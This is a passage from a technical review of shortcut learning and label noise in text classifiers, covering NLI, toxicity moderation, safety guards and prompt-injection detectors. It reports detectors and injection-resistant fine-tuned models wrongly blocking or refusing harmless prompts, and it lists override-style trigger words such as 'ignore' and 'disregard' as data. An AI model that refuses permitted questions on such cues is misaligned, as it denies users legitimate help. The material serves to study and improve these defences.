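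3. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label, and repeat the test on held-out examples. The ten with the best combination of strength, coverage and precision go forward.
4. The method checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often on conflict examples.
5. The editing test described earlier removes the pattern from real examples. A cue counts as used if this lowers the probability of the associated label by more than three points on average and the change is statistically significant.

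On MNLI, 625 proposals led to ten candidates. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six, and these results were the same in all three training runs of each model. In the table, a higher odds ratio means a stronger association with the label.

| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average fall in probability after editing | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 points | Both |
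| More than half of the words shared | Entailment | 3.2 | 13.2 points | Both |
| High ratio of shared to total words | Entailment | 3.1 | 11.4 points | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 points | Both |
| "Never", "none" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | 8.6 points | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 points | Both |
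| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.1 | 10.1 points | BERT |
| "Is", "was" or similar, then "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 points | BERT |
| "And" or "but", then "never" or "always" | Contradiction | 3.4 | 6.7 points | BERT |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 points | Neither |

The evidence that no model uses the strong correlation in the last row is weak, although this row seems to be the clearest such case. The estimated effect is about as large as those for several cues that passed the test, but it did not reach significance because only 27 edited pairs were available, too few to detect an effect of that size reliably.

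The three cues that only BERT used are better evidence that a cue's correlation with the label doesn't show that a model uses it. The same edits clearly lowered BERT's probabilities but changed RoBERTa's by less than three points. A cue's odds ratio also didn't predict how large its effect was. Shared words had some of the lowest odds ratios and the largest effects, perhaps because they occur in so many examples.

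The count of nine overstates how many separate shortcuts BERT has, because three of the cues measure word overlap, five involve negation or absolute words, and the edits often removed several at once. A paraphrase that shares few words with the premise may also be harder to understand, which would lower the probability even for a classifier without a shortcut.

**Sentiment.** Ravuru and Srivastava found that removing candidate words from film reviews changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average. They tested the candidates that occurred often enough, which were five words on one data set and eight on the other. The candidates had average odds ratios of about 5, but Ravuru and Srivastava expected the null result because words such as "superb" express what the task measures. The result comes from a single training run on each data set and, as noted earlier, the edits had to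 preserve each review's verdict.

**Toxicity.** On the CivilComments collection of online comments, both models used all ten candidate cues. Editing out a cue lowered the probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 percentage points. Six cues involve words for religious, racial or sexual identities, and the others include insults, interjections and frequent use of "you". Insults had the largest effect, but they are arguably part of the intended signal. The effect of "you" may come partly from insults that the same edits removed. When the edits had to remove one cue and keep the rest, interjections no longer had a significant effect on BERT.

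A search based on single-word statistics would have missed much of this, because the ten strongest words it found on CivilComments were all insults and included no identity words.

RoBERTa outperformed BERT on HANS but not on CivilComments, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.7 per cent, against 59.0 per cent for BERT. Better pretraining can make grammar easier for a model to use, but it doesn't remove a correlation between identity and toxicity from the fine-tuning data.

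Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first three steps on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. Each item pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. In the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, answers longer than 300 words were more often rejected, with an odds ratio of 6.4. In the safety part, apologetic language indicated the preferred answer, with an odds ratio of 25.5. In mathematics, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7. In the part on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidates passed.

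They describe these patterns as known reward-model biases but did not test any reward model. A model that favoured long answers would lose points on the part about staying on topic. Not every pattern is a shortcut, either. The highest odds ratio, 161, was for refusals of requests that mentioned personal information, and refusing may well have been the right answer.

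## Toxicity and safety classifiers trained on messy data

Toxicity classifiers detect abusive comments, and safety classifiers, also called guards or safeguards, screen what people type into a chatbot. Both learn from messy data. Some flaws in the data make the classes overlap, while others make them too easy to separate, and the theory predicts different failures in the two cases.

### Kinds of mess and their predicted effects

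Annotators often disagree about whether a comment is toxic. If their disagreement is unrelated to any cue, it acts as random label noise, which lowers the classifier's confidence without pushing it to learn a harder signal. But disagreement may also depend on a cue, such as dialect. Suppose a classifier can detect intent perfectly, and annotators wrongly mark 15 per cent of harmless comments in one dialect as toxic, but only 5 per cent of other harmless comments. The best-fitting score for a harmless comment is then $\ln(0.15/0.85)\approx-1.7$ in the dialect and $\ln(0.05/0.95)\approx-2.9$ otherwise. The dialect adds 1.2 to the score although it has no connection with intent. A platform that blocks comments with a toxicity probability above 50 per cent would allow both kinds, but with a threshold of 10 per cent it would block every harmless comment in the dialect and no other harmless comments.

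A majority vote among annotators reduces random errors but can make shared errors more frequent. If each of five annotators has a 30 per cent chance of calling a harmless comment toxic, the majority does so only 16 per cent of the time. If the chance is 60 per cent because most annotators misread the comment's dialect, the majority is wrong 68 per cent of the time.

Vague policies lead annotators to apply different rules to the same text. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a language model's instructions. Two annotators labelled the same 200 prompts. They agreed on whether a prompt was harmless in 199 cases, but on whether it was "security-adjacent" in only 151, mostly because one annotator applied that category more broadly. If prompts are assigned to such annotators at random, the classes overlap. If each annotator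 labels a different batch, a large model may instead learn each annotator's rule, as in the earlier example of the careless annotator.

A cue such as the word "gay" can also point to the wrong class in correctly labelled data, because the word appears both in abuse and in ordinary conversation. The comments that this cue misclassifies should keep the word's weight finite, and should still let the classifier learn intent unless it memorises them.

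Pooling datasets creates another problem, because some contain only attacks and others only harmless text. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. After two similar datasets were merged, six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. The class shares imply that a classifier could be right about 90 per cent of the time by recognising only each prompt's source and choosing that source's more common label, which would make source as predictive as "kill" in the threat filter.

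Fomin trained a logistic regression on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, to distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones. The area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin left out one whole source at a time and tested on it. The classifier wrongly flagged less than 1 per cent of the business emails in the Enron collection when the training data included other Enron emails, and 17 per cent when it included none.

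Fomin does not claim that shortcuts caused this drop, although reliance on source would explain it. Disabling 14 features whose weights depended on particular sources changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. Accuracy also fell from 94.5 to 69.1 per cent on a dataset that was half malicious and half harmless, where recognising the source gives no information about the label. Another possible explanation is that new sources contain unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

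Language models write many of the training examples for safety classifiers. If the harmful and harmless examples follow different sentence patterns, a classifier may be able to separate them by those patterns alone. Because of gradient starvation, it should then score well on new examples of the same kind but learn little about intent, and it should confidently misclassify harmless text that follows the usual pattern of a harmful prompt.

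### Identity words and dialect in human-labelled data

Researchers first studied these problems in toxicity data that people had written and labelled. Dixon and colleagues (2018) found that classifiers flagged harmless comments that mentioned certain groups. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that markers of African-American English were more strongly associated with hate-speech labels than markers of what they called White-aligned English. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes this history and tests whether commercial moderation services still have the same biases.

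The test sets included CivilComments, also used in earlier experiments, in which several annotators labelled each comment, and HateXplain, which contains shorter texts. In HateXplain, 85 per cent of the sentences containing neutral words for minority groups were labelled "hate speech". If such a word were the only available cue, the best log-odds score for these sentences would be $\ln(0.85/0.15)\approx1.7$. A classifier that learned this score would fit HateXplain well but would wrongly flag many comments on a forum where most mentions of minorities are harmless.

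Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five services between March and August 2024. The table shows the services' error rates and the share of wrong flags that the researchers attributed to a neutral mention of a group. That share comes from a manual review of 928 wrong flags on HateXplain and ToxiGen, a partly machine-written set of prejudiced and harmless statements.

| Service | Harmless CivilComments flagged | Toxic CivilComments missed | Harmless HateXplain texts flagged | Reviewed wrong flags due to a neutral mention |
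|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 44.2% | 20% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 76.8% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 61.2% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 41.1% | 15% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 42.3% | 6% |

The error rates depend partly on the threshold for flagging a comment, which customers can change. A more direct test of bias compared about 35,000 pairs of sentences in which words for majority and minority groups were swapped. Replacing the majority word with "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on average, but most services gave lower scores to sentences with words for Latin American people than to those with "white". The swaps usually changed the scores of harmless sentences more than those of hateful ones, as expected from the logistic formula, in which a probability already close to 1 changes less for the same change in input.

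The services' reliance on identity words and slurs may also explain why they missed so much prejudice expressed without such words. On ToxiGen, Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of the harmless statements but missed 75.4 per cent of the hateful ones.

The recent evidence on dialect is weaker. In the manual review, dialect explained between 1 and 7 per cent of each service's wrong flags, and reclaimed slurs explained up to 10 per cent. These shares depend on how many such sentences the test data contain, so they do not show how often a service flags harmless comments in a dialect. The reviewers also thought that 2 to 13 per cent of the flags counted as wrong were correct, so some of the services' apparent errors may be labelling mistakes.

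The audit does not measure how much the classes overlap. Hartmann and colleagues calculated the CivilComments error rates using only comments on which all annotators agreed, which removes the most ambiguous cases. The services' training data are also private, so outsiders can't calculate how much the best classifier for those data would rely on identity words. UNMASK provides more direct evidence, since its editing tests found large effects of identity words in BERT and RoBERTa trained on CivilComments itself. But those tests do not show how much of this reliance the best classifier would share. Annotator disagreement and unreliable cues therefore make it plausible that human-labelled toxicity data belong to the overlapping regime, but they are not a direct measurement of overlap.

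### Questions and commands in synthetic safety data

In synthetic data, harmful and harmless prompts can differ in their grammar. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, examined the training data of WildGuard, a safety classifier trained largely on machine-written prompts. The harmless prompts were typically questions, such as "How do I crush the competition and come out on top?" The harmful ones tended to be commands, such as requests to write a threatening email.

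To find the words most associated with each label, they used local mutual information,

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,y)=p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)},$$

which is high for a word $w$ that is both common with label $y$ and more common with it than expected. The five strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark and the words "I", "what", "how" and "can". These reveal little about intent, because people can ask harmful questions and give harmless commands.

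Tasawong and colleagues then made meaningless prompts from words associated with the harmful label. WildGuard and NemoGuard, another safety classifier, generally flagged these prompts more often as the number of words grew, and more often than prompts made from random words. The test shows that the words affect the classifiers but, like the single-word tests described earlier, it relies on unnatural inputs.

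Six safety classifiers were also evaluated on six standard test sets. Their average precision, the share of flagged prompts that were harmful, ranged from 61.3 to 82.9 per cent. Their average recall, the share of harmful prompts they flagged, ranged from 66.2 to 93.6 per cent. The table compares WildGuard's precision and recall on each test set with the words in that set's harmless prompts.

| Prompts | Safe-associated words in harmless prompts | Harm-associated words in harmless prompts | WildGuard's precision | WildGuard's recall |
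|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard training data | 33.0% | 16.5% | – | – |
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 98.4% | 91.5% |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% | 27.6% | 92.6% | 85.1% |
| OR-Bench | 14.6% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 99.2% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 23.8% | 57.4% | 91.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3% | 26.3% | 58.2% | 95.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 68.8% | 99.0% |

Precision was highest on XSTest, whose harmless prompts most resemble those in the training data. However, it was not lowest on JailbreakBench, whose harmless prompts are the least similar. The test sets also contain different proportions of harmful prompts, which affects precision even if a classifier's error rates stay the same.

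The XSTest results also show that WildGuard does more than distinguish questions from commands. In the test set's harmful prompts, 36.2 per cent of the words are safe-associated and only 13.5 per cent are harm-associated, so by this measure the prompts look like harmless training examples. A classifier that relied only on these words would miss most of the harmful prompts, but WildGuard caught 91.5 per cent, so it must have learned other signs of harm.

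Shire and Kim measured most directly how well surface form separates such data. They trained a linear classifier whose only input is which words and pairs of words occur in a prompt. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.996 on test examples that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had paraphrased from other examples or written from templates, and 0.947 on test examples from other sources. The first group contains a larger share of attacks, which by itself raises F1. Converting the scores into errors avoids this problem and gives about 6 errors in the 934 GPT-4o-mini examples (0.7 per cent) and about 135 in the other 2,984 (4.5 per cent).

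A model that ignores word order beyond neighbouring pairs can therefore separate template-based data almost completely. This supports the idea of a nearly separable regime, although new test examples from the same templates are easier for any classifier. None of these studies trained the same classifier on both human-labelled toxicity data and synthetic safety data, so the full contrast between the two regimes remains an inference. The studies also didn't track the gradient during training, which would show whether the surface cues left too little training signal for learning intent.

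### Why weakening a cue trades one error for another

Tasawong and colleagues also tried to reduce WildGuard's reliance on particular words without retraining it. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps its vocabulary, and ran WildGuard on the shuffled version. They then subtracted part of the shuffled prompt's score from the original prompt's score, subtracting more when the prompt contained more of those particular words.

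For harm-associated words, the full correction raised average precision from 69.2 to 75.0 per cent and lowered recall from 93.6 to 86.3 per cent. For safe-associated words, it lowered precision to 65.1 per cent and raised recall to 95.0 per cent.

The threat filter illustrates why this happens. On 1,000 messages, half of them threats, the optimal filter with keyword weight 2 catches 484 threats and wrongly flags 16 harmless messages. If the presence of "kill" no longer adds to the score but its absence still subtracts 2, the only decisions that change are those on messages containing the word and exactly two of the five signs of intent. The filter used to flag all 33 of these messages, 23 threats and 10 harmless, and now lets them through. Precision rises from 96.8 to 98.7 per cent, and recall falls from 96.8 to 92.2 per cent.

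The filter has no other feature that separates the 23 threats from the 10 harmless messages well enough to change this trade-off. Removing the keyword's contribution undoes both the errors it caused and the correct decisions it made possible. A filter that detected intent better might miss fewer threats and flag fewer harmless messages.

The trade-off between wrong flags and missed harm depends on the data. On the gaming forum, where "kill" is uninformative, the same change would free 51 harmless messages but miss 13 threats. If WildGuard's averages described a single test set with 1,000 harmful prompts, the full correction would prevent about 129 wrong flags but miss 73 more harmful prompts. This trade-off is better than in the filter's training data but worse than on the forum. It suggests that harm-associated words still carried useful information on the tests, although the proportion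 of harmful prompts also affects the trade-off.

WildGuard's F1 score rose from 79.6 to 80.8 per cent when Tasawong and colleagues subtracted 60 or 80 per cent of the estimated word effect, but only to 80.2 per cent when they subtracted all of it. This is consistent with the words being useful for classifying these test sets but having too much weight in WildGuard. The evidence comes from WildGuard alone, and other safety classifiers may respond differently.

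### Harmless text that prompt-injection detectors block

Prompt injection detectors have a similar problem with words such as "ignore", which are common in attacks but also have everyday uses. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) report that a popular detector from ProtectAI classified "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" as an attack. They identified words that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary prompts, and used GPT-4o-mini to write 339 harmless sentences that each contain one to three of these words. The table shows how often different systems correctly classified these sentences, ordinary harmless prompts and attacks.

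| System | Harmless sentences with trigger words | Ordinary harmless prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fmops | 5.6% | 34.6% | 93.5% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| PromptGuard | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |

The first three detectors also blocked about two thirds or more of ordinary harmless prompts, so trigger words explain only part of their failure. The effect of trigger words is clearest in ProtectAI's detector, which scored 30 points lower on sentences containing them than on ordinary prompts. Li and Liu describe its score of 56.6 per cent as close to random guessing, but a score on harmless text alone has no fixed chance level, since a detector that never blocked anything would score 100 per cent.

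Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested detectors on 113 harmless prompts from the same benchmark, each with three trigger words. ProtectAI's detector blocked 53.9 per cent of these prompts, compared with 13.8 per cent of ordinary harmless prompts, and LakeraGuard blocked 58.5 per cent, compared with 9.1 per cent. The researchers write that a single trigger word raises wrongful refusals by 40 to 50 points in both detectors and language models fine-tuned to resist injection, but they measured a difference that large in only these two of the five detectors and in none of the fine-tuned models.

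Deleting the trigger words gave a better estimate of their effect. It reduced the share of prompts that ProtectAI's detector blocked from 53.9 to 23.8 per cent, so the words explain most of the difference from ordinary prompts. For LakeraGuard, the share fell only from 58.5 to 47.7 per cent, so the words explain about a fifth of the difference, and something else about these prompts must explain the rest. PromptGuard 2, a newer version of the detector that did worst in Li and Liu's test, blocked only 11.5 per cent of the prompts with trigger words, but it caught only 37 per cent of attacks in Shire and Kim's main test.

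Position can also be a misleading cue, because the malicious instruction comes late in the prompt in many training sets for injection defences. Li and colleagues put two unrelated, harmless exam questions into one prompt and gave it to Llama 3, a language model, before and after fine-tuning with a defence called StruQ. On questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the original model refused the first question 0.5 per cent of the time and the second 4 per cent. After fine-tuning, it refused the first 6 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent. With another defence, SecAlign, the figures were 3.5 and 34 per cent. All the fine-tuned models refused the second question more often than the first, but the gap varied widely.

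#### Evidence from a model whose weights are visible

*PIDS-Bench* tests whether detectors block real questions about security. Shire and Kim trained the linear model described above and two pretrained language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, on the same data. They then tested all three detectors on 872 harmless prompts from public collections, selected for mentioning topics such as security or system prompts, and on 600 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks.

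| Detector | F1 on the main test set | Ordinary harmless prompts blocked | Public security-related prompts blocked | Specially written prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |

The rates on these prompts show that a detector can do well on the main test set and still have a high error rate on a particular kind of harmless text. Because the prompts are a stress test, the rates do not predict how often a detector would block typical users.

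The words that push the linear model towards "attack" include "tool" (weight 5.9), "internal" (5.8), "disregard" (5.2), "system" (5.1) and "hidden" (4.1). Security-related questions often need such words. References to systems, tools or context occur in 39.2 per cent of the public prompts, and terms such as "disregard" or "guidelines" in 22.7 per cent. The model gave an attack probability of 85 per cent to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking. The request is about defending against attacks but shares much of their vocabulary.

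The classifier gave even larger weights to common words such as "and", "the" and "you". These words carry almost no information about intent, so their weights probably reflect differences in style, length or source. GPT-4o-mini had rewritten all the harmless training prompts, while about half of the attacks came from public attack collections. A classifier could use this difference in source as well as any difference in meaning, but Shire and Kim do not test this explanation.

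The neural detectors' weights cannot be interpreted in the same way, but their errors also vary with the surface form of the prompt. DeBERTa wrongly blocked 59.1 per cent of public prompts that contained explicit instruction patterns, such as "act as a" or "imagine you are", and 24.7 per cent of those without them. This resembles the association between commands and harm in WildGuard's training data. The source of a prompt also had a smaller effect, which the prompt's structure did not explain.

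DeBERTa also made errors with high confidence. In one training run, it gave 32.1 per cent of all the harmless stress-test prompts an attack probability of at least 90 per cent, and 62.8 per cent a probability of at most 10 per cent, with few in between. The theory predicts large scores when a model fits nearly separable data, but other causes could produce the same pattern. Raising the threshold did not solve the problem. When F1 on the main test set had to stay at 0.95 or higher, the lowest achievable rate of wrongful blocking on the public prompts averaged 22.6 per cent.

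Because attacks are rare, most of a classifier's flags can be false alarms even if its error rate on ordinary text is low. At DeBERTa's usual threshold, 89.3 per cent of its flags would be correct if one prompt in ten were an attack, but only 7 per cent if one in 1,000 were.

#### What happens when the harmless examples change

Li and Liu also observed the trade-off between blocking harmless text and missing attacks. When they applied a standard method for reducing shortcuts to their own detector, its accuracy on harmless sentences with trigger words rose from 64.3 to 86.7 per cent, but its detection of attacks fell from 76.0 to 65.5 per cent. When they instead retrained the detector with 1,000 additional harmless examples containing words it had wrongly treated as attacks, its accuracy on the harmless sentences was 87.3 per cent and it detected 77.4 per cent of attacks.

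However, GPT-4o-mini wrote both the additional training examples and the test sentences from the same instructions, so the detector may have learned to associate their style with harmless text.

Shire and Kim's results make that a serious possibility. They added 419 harmless security-related prompts, written in a similar way to the custom test prompts, to their training data. The share of those test prompts that DeBERTa blocked fell from 48.1 to 0.1 per cent, but the share of public prompts it blocked fell only from 31.4 to 31.0 per cent. DistilBERT's rates fell from 48.4 to 1.2 per cent on the test prompts and from 46.1 to 39.0 per cent on the public ones. Varying the number of added prompts between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference to the rate on public prompts. The detectors had learned that one more kind of text was harmless, but they had not learned a distinction that applied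 to other text.

### Label noise and the type of model

The experiments on over-blocking do not isolate the effect of wrong labels. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) provides some evidence on this effect by flipping training labels at random. Na trained LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter safety classifier that outputs only a label, on 127,465 examples. The table compares LeanGuard with a smaller T5 language model trained to output the same labels. The F1 scores are averages over tests of harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals.

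| Labels flipped | LeanGuard's F1 | T5's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.0% | 80.0% |
| 10% | 82.2% | 78.7% |
| 20% | 81.5% | 77.0% |
| 30% | 80.6% | 75.4% |

Both models trained on each example only once, so they had little chance to memorise wrong labels. In theory, random label flips then reduce confidence much more than they change decisions, which is consistent with LeanGuard's small loss. T5 lost almost twice as much, but the two models differ in size, pretraining and architecture, and the experiment does not show which difference matters.

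The scores also don't show whether noise increased reliance on shortcuts. Earlier calculations showed that random label flips can make a linear classifier depend more on its strongest cue. If that cue is also reliable in the test data, F1 may hardly change. The flips in the LeanGuard experiment were also unrelated to the text, unlike mistakes that annotators make because of a dialect or an identity word. LeanGuard's tolerance of random noise is therefore weak evidence about the kinds of noise most likely to bias a classifier.

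Na also tested whether a safety classifier does better if it writes out its reasoning before giving a label. With the same Llama 3.2 model and training data, average F1 was 81.4 per cent with or without written reasoning. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless text, LeanGuard caught 44.8 per cent of harmful text and a reasoning model caught 10.1 per cent. Na did not train the reasoning model on noisy labels, so these results do not show which type tolerates noise better.

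Reasoning may do little to correct a first impression based on a keyword. When Na regenerated the reasoning model's reasoning several times and took a majority vote, the verdict changed for only about 5 per cent of inputs. A classifier on the model's internal activations was also about as confident early in the reasoning as at the end. These results suggest that the verdict was largely fixed before the model wrote its reasons. They apply to models trained on examples of reasoning that already supported the correct label, and other training methods might produce reasoning that changes the verdict more often.

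## Remedies and how label noise affects them

Training labels alone don't reveal which cue is intended, so every remedy for shortcut learning needs extra information or an extra assumption. Engineers may record the shortcut's value in each example, use a model's mistakes to find the conflict examples, add new data, or make a model use several cues in the hope that one is the intended cue. Label noise can undermine all of these approaches, but some tolerate far more noise than others.

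### Training with known groups

If the shortcut's value is known for every training example, the examples can be sorted into groups, such as waterbirds on land. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues applied to large neural networks, minimises the average loss of the group that is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i(\theta),$$

where $n_g$ is the size of group $g$ and $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. The algorithm trains on all groups at once and gives more weight to those with a high loss.

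A network that fits every training example has almost no training loss in any group, so group DRO has nothing to correct. With ordinary settings, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1 per cent with or without group DRO. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on the weights, group DRO reached 86.7 per cent, while standard training with the same penalty reached 37.8 per cent. Stopping training early worked about as well as the penalty.

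A simpler remedy is to balance the groups, either by discarding examples until all groups are the same size or by sampling each example with a weight proportional to $1/n_g$, where $n_g$ is the size of its group. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared these baselines with more elaborate methods, trying 50 settings for each method on each data set. The table shows worst-group accuracy. The method "Just Train Twice" gives more weight to examples an earlier model got wrong.

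| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Sampling classes equally | No | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Sampling groups equally | Yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Discarding data to equalise groups | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
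| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Discarding data came within two points of group DRO on average and took a seventh of the time. Group DRO had a clear advantage only on MultiNLI, where the shortcut is a negation word in the second sentence. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this shortcut helps on too few examples for balancing to matter much. In their simulated data, equal sampling worked only if training stopped early, while discarding examples worked without early stopping. This fits the earlier finding that reweighting loses its effect once a model memorises its training set.

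Equal group sizes don't guarantee equal accuracy. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a network can be less accurate on a group that is more complex for it to model, even without an obvious shortcut.

### When the group labels are wrong

Suppose the shortcut conflicts with the intended signal in 50 of 1,000 training examples, and the recorded value of the shortcut is wrong in a random 10 per cent. Then 45 of the 50 still look like conflict examples, but so do 95 of the other 950. If we then discard examples from the larger apparent group until the two groups are the same size, only 16 per cent of the remaining examples really conflict, instead of the intended 50 per cent. Even a 5 per cent error rate lowers the share to 25 per cent.

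Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, proved that in an idealised linear model with unlimited data, discarding and reweighting lose accuracy at the same rate as errors in the group labels increase. At a 50 per cent error rate, neither does better than training without balancing. In their experiments on CelebA, a method that ignored group labels did better than balancing once 10 per cent of the gender labels were wrong. On Waterbirds, wrong background labels had little effect because the data used for retraining already showed birds equally often on both backgrounds.

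Wrong class labels also put examples in the wrong group. The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and only 56 waterbirds on land. Flipping 10 per cent of the labels would add about 350 landbirds to the 50 correctly labelled waterbirds on land, so seven of every eight examples recorded in that group would be landbirds. If training gives the recorded groups equal weight, even a model that distinguishes the birds perfectly should be only 53 per cent confident that a landbird on land is a landbird. It would still classify every bird correctly, but small mistakes in recognition could change many of its answers.

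*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how label noise affects group DRO. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.6 per cent with the original labels to 72.9 per cent with 10 per cent of labels flipped, and to 52.2 per cent with 30 per cent flipped.

### Inferring conflict examples from mistakes

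Recording the shortcut for every training example is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid this by training a first model briefly and collecting the examples it gets wrong into an error set $E$. A second model then trains with extra weight on those examples:

$$\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell_i(\theta)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell_i(\theta).$$

The method assumes that the first model relies on the shortcut and therefore misclassifies mainly conflict examples. It raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6 to 86.7 per cent on Waterbirds and from 47.2 to 81.1 per cent on CelebA.

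Even without added noise, the error set contained many examples besides the conflict examples. Liu and colleagues' figures for Waterbirds imply that 46 per cent of the set were conflict examples and 53 per cent were waterbirds on water. The first model often misclassified waterbirds on any background, probably because they make up only 23 per cent of the data. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy by six points, so in this case they helped.

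Mislabelled examples in the error set do not help correct the shortcut. If 50 of 1,000 examples are conflict examples and 10 per cent of all labels are flipped at random, a first model that has learned only the shortcut will disagree, on average, with 140 recorded labels: 45 on correctly labelled conflict examples and 95 on mislabelled ordinary ones. The other five conflict examples have wrong labels that match the shortcut, so the model appears to get them right. Mislabelled examples therefore make up about 68 per cent of the error set.

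The table shows what happens in the second stage if the model can read both cues perfectly and cannot memorise individual examples.

| Extra weight $\lambda$ | Share of total weight on wrong labels | Share of total weight where the shortcut matches the recorded label | Best-fitting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 86% | Follow the intended signal |
| 6 | 34% | 51% | Follow the intended signal |
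| 19 | 51% | 24% | Do the opposite of the shortcut |
| 50 | 60% | 11% | Do the opposite of the shortcut |

With clean labels, a factor of 19 would balance the 50 conflict examples against the other 950. With noise, any factor above 9 makes it best to contradict the shortcut, which gives the wrong answer for 95 per cent of correctly labelled data. A factor of about 6 removes the shortcut's correlation with the label and still favours the intended signal. The method therefore still works with noise, but over a much narrower range of factors. Idrissi and colleagues tried factors from 4 to 100.

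Methods that train only on a model's mistakes do even worse. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) introduced SELF, which can retrain a network's last layer on the misclassified examples with the highest loss. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues tested this version on Waterbirds in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024). Flipping 10 per cent of the retraining labels lowered its worst-group accuracy from 92.8 to 7.6 per cent. Such a low score makes sense if nearly all the selected examples were mislabelled, since the last layer would then learn to give the opposite of the right answer.

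Making the first model resistant to label noise does not solve this problem. Stromberg and colleagues point out that such a model's predictions will differ from the wrong labels, so the mislabelled examples still end up in the error set.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) instead gives extra weight only to groups that a simple rule can describe. A rule such as "waterbirds on land" can pick out conflict examples, but no simple rule can pick out randomly mislabelled ones. When label noise was added to Waterbirds and CelebA, this method did significantly better than Just Train Twice. It should help less when the errors follow a simple rule, as when annotators misread a dialect.

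### Clustering a network's early outputs

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, look at how a network's outputs differ within each class instead of counting its mistakes. They prove that in the first steps of training a wide two-layer network, a shortcut's contribution to the output grows approximately in proportion to

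$$\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}\,\|v_s\|^2\,t,$$

where $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ count the examples with shortcut $s$ in the two classes, $n$ is the total number of examples, $\|v_s\|$ is the shortcut's scale and $t$ is the number of steps. A large, strongly correlated shortcut therefore quickly separates the outputs for conflict examples from those for other examples of the same class.

The SPARE method clusters the model's outputs within each class after one or two passes through the data, then samples small clusters more often. Its worst-group accuracy was 91.6 per cent on Waterbirds and 90.3 per cent on CelebA.

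The advantage was larger on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are shortcuts for the type of car. SPARE reached 76.9 per cent, compared with 55.8 per cent for Just Train Twice. Just Train Twice missed many conflict examples and gave the rest a very large weight. Reducing reliance on one shortcut then increased reliance on the other. SPARE also found an unplanned shortcut in a subset of ImageNet, where a network associated green leaves with insects. Resampling raised accuracy on frogs without the usual background from 80.8 to 92.3 per cent.

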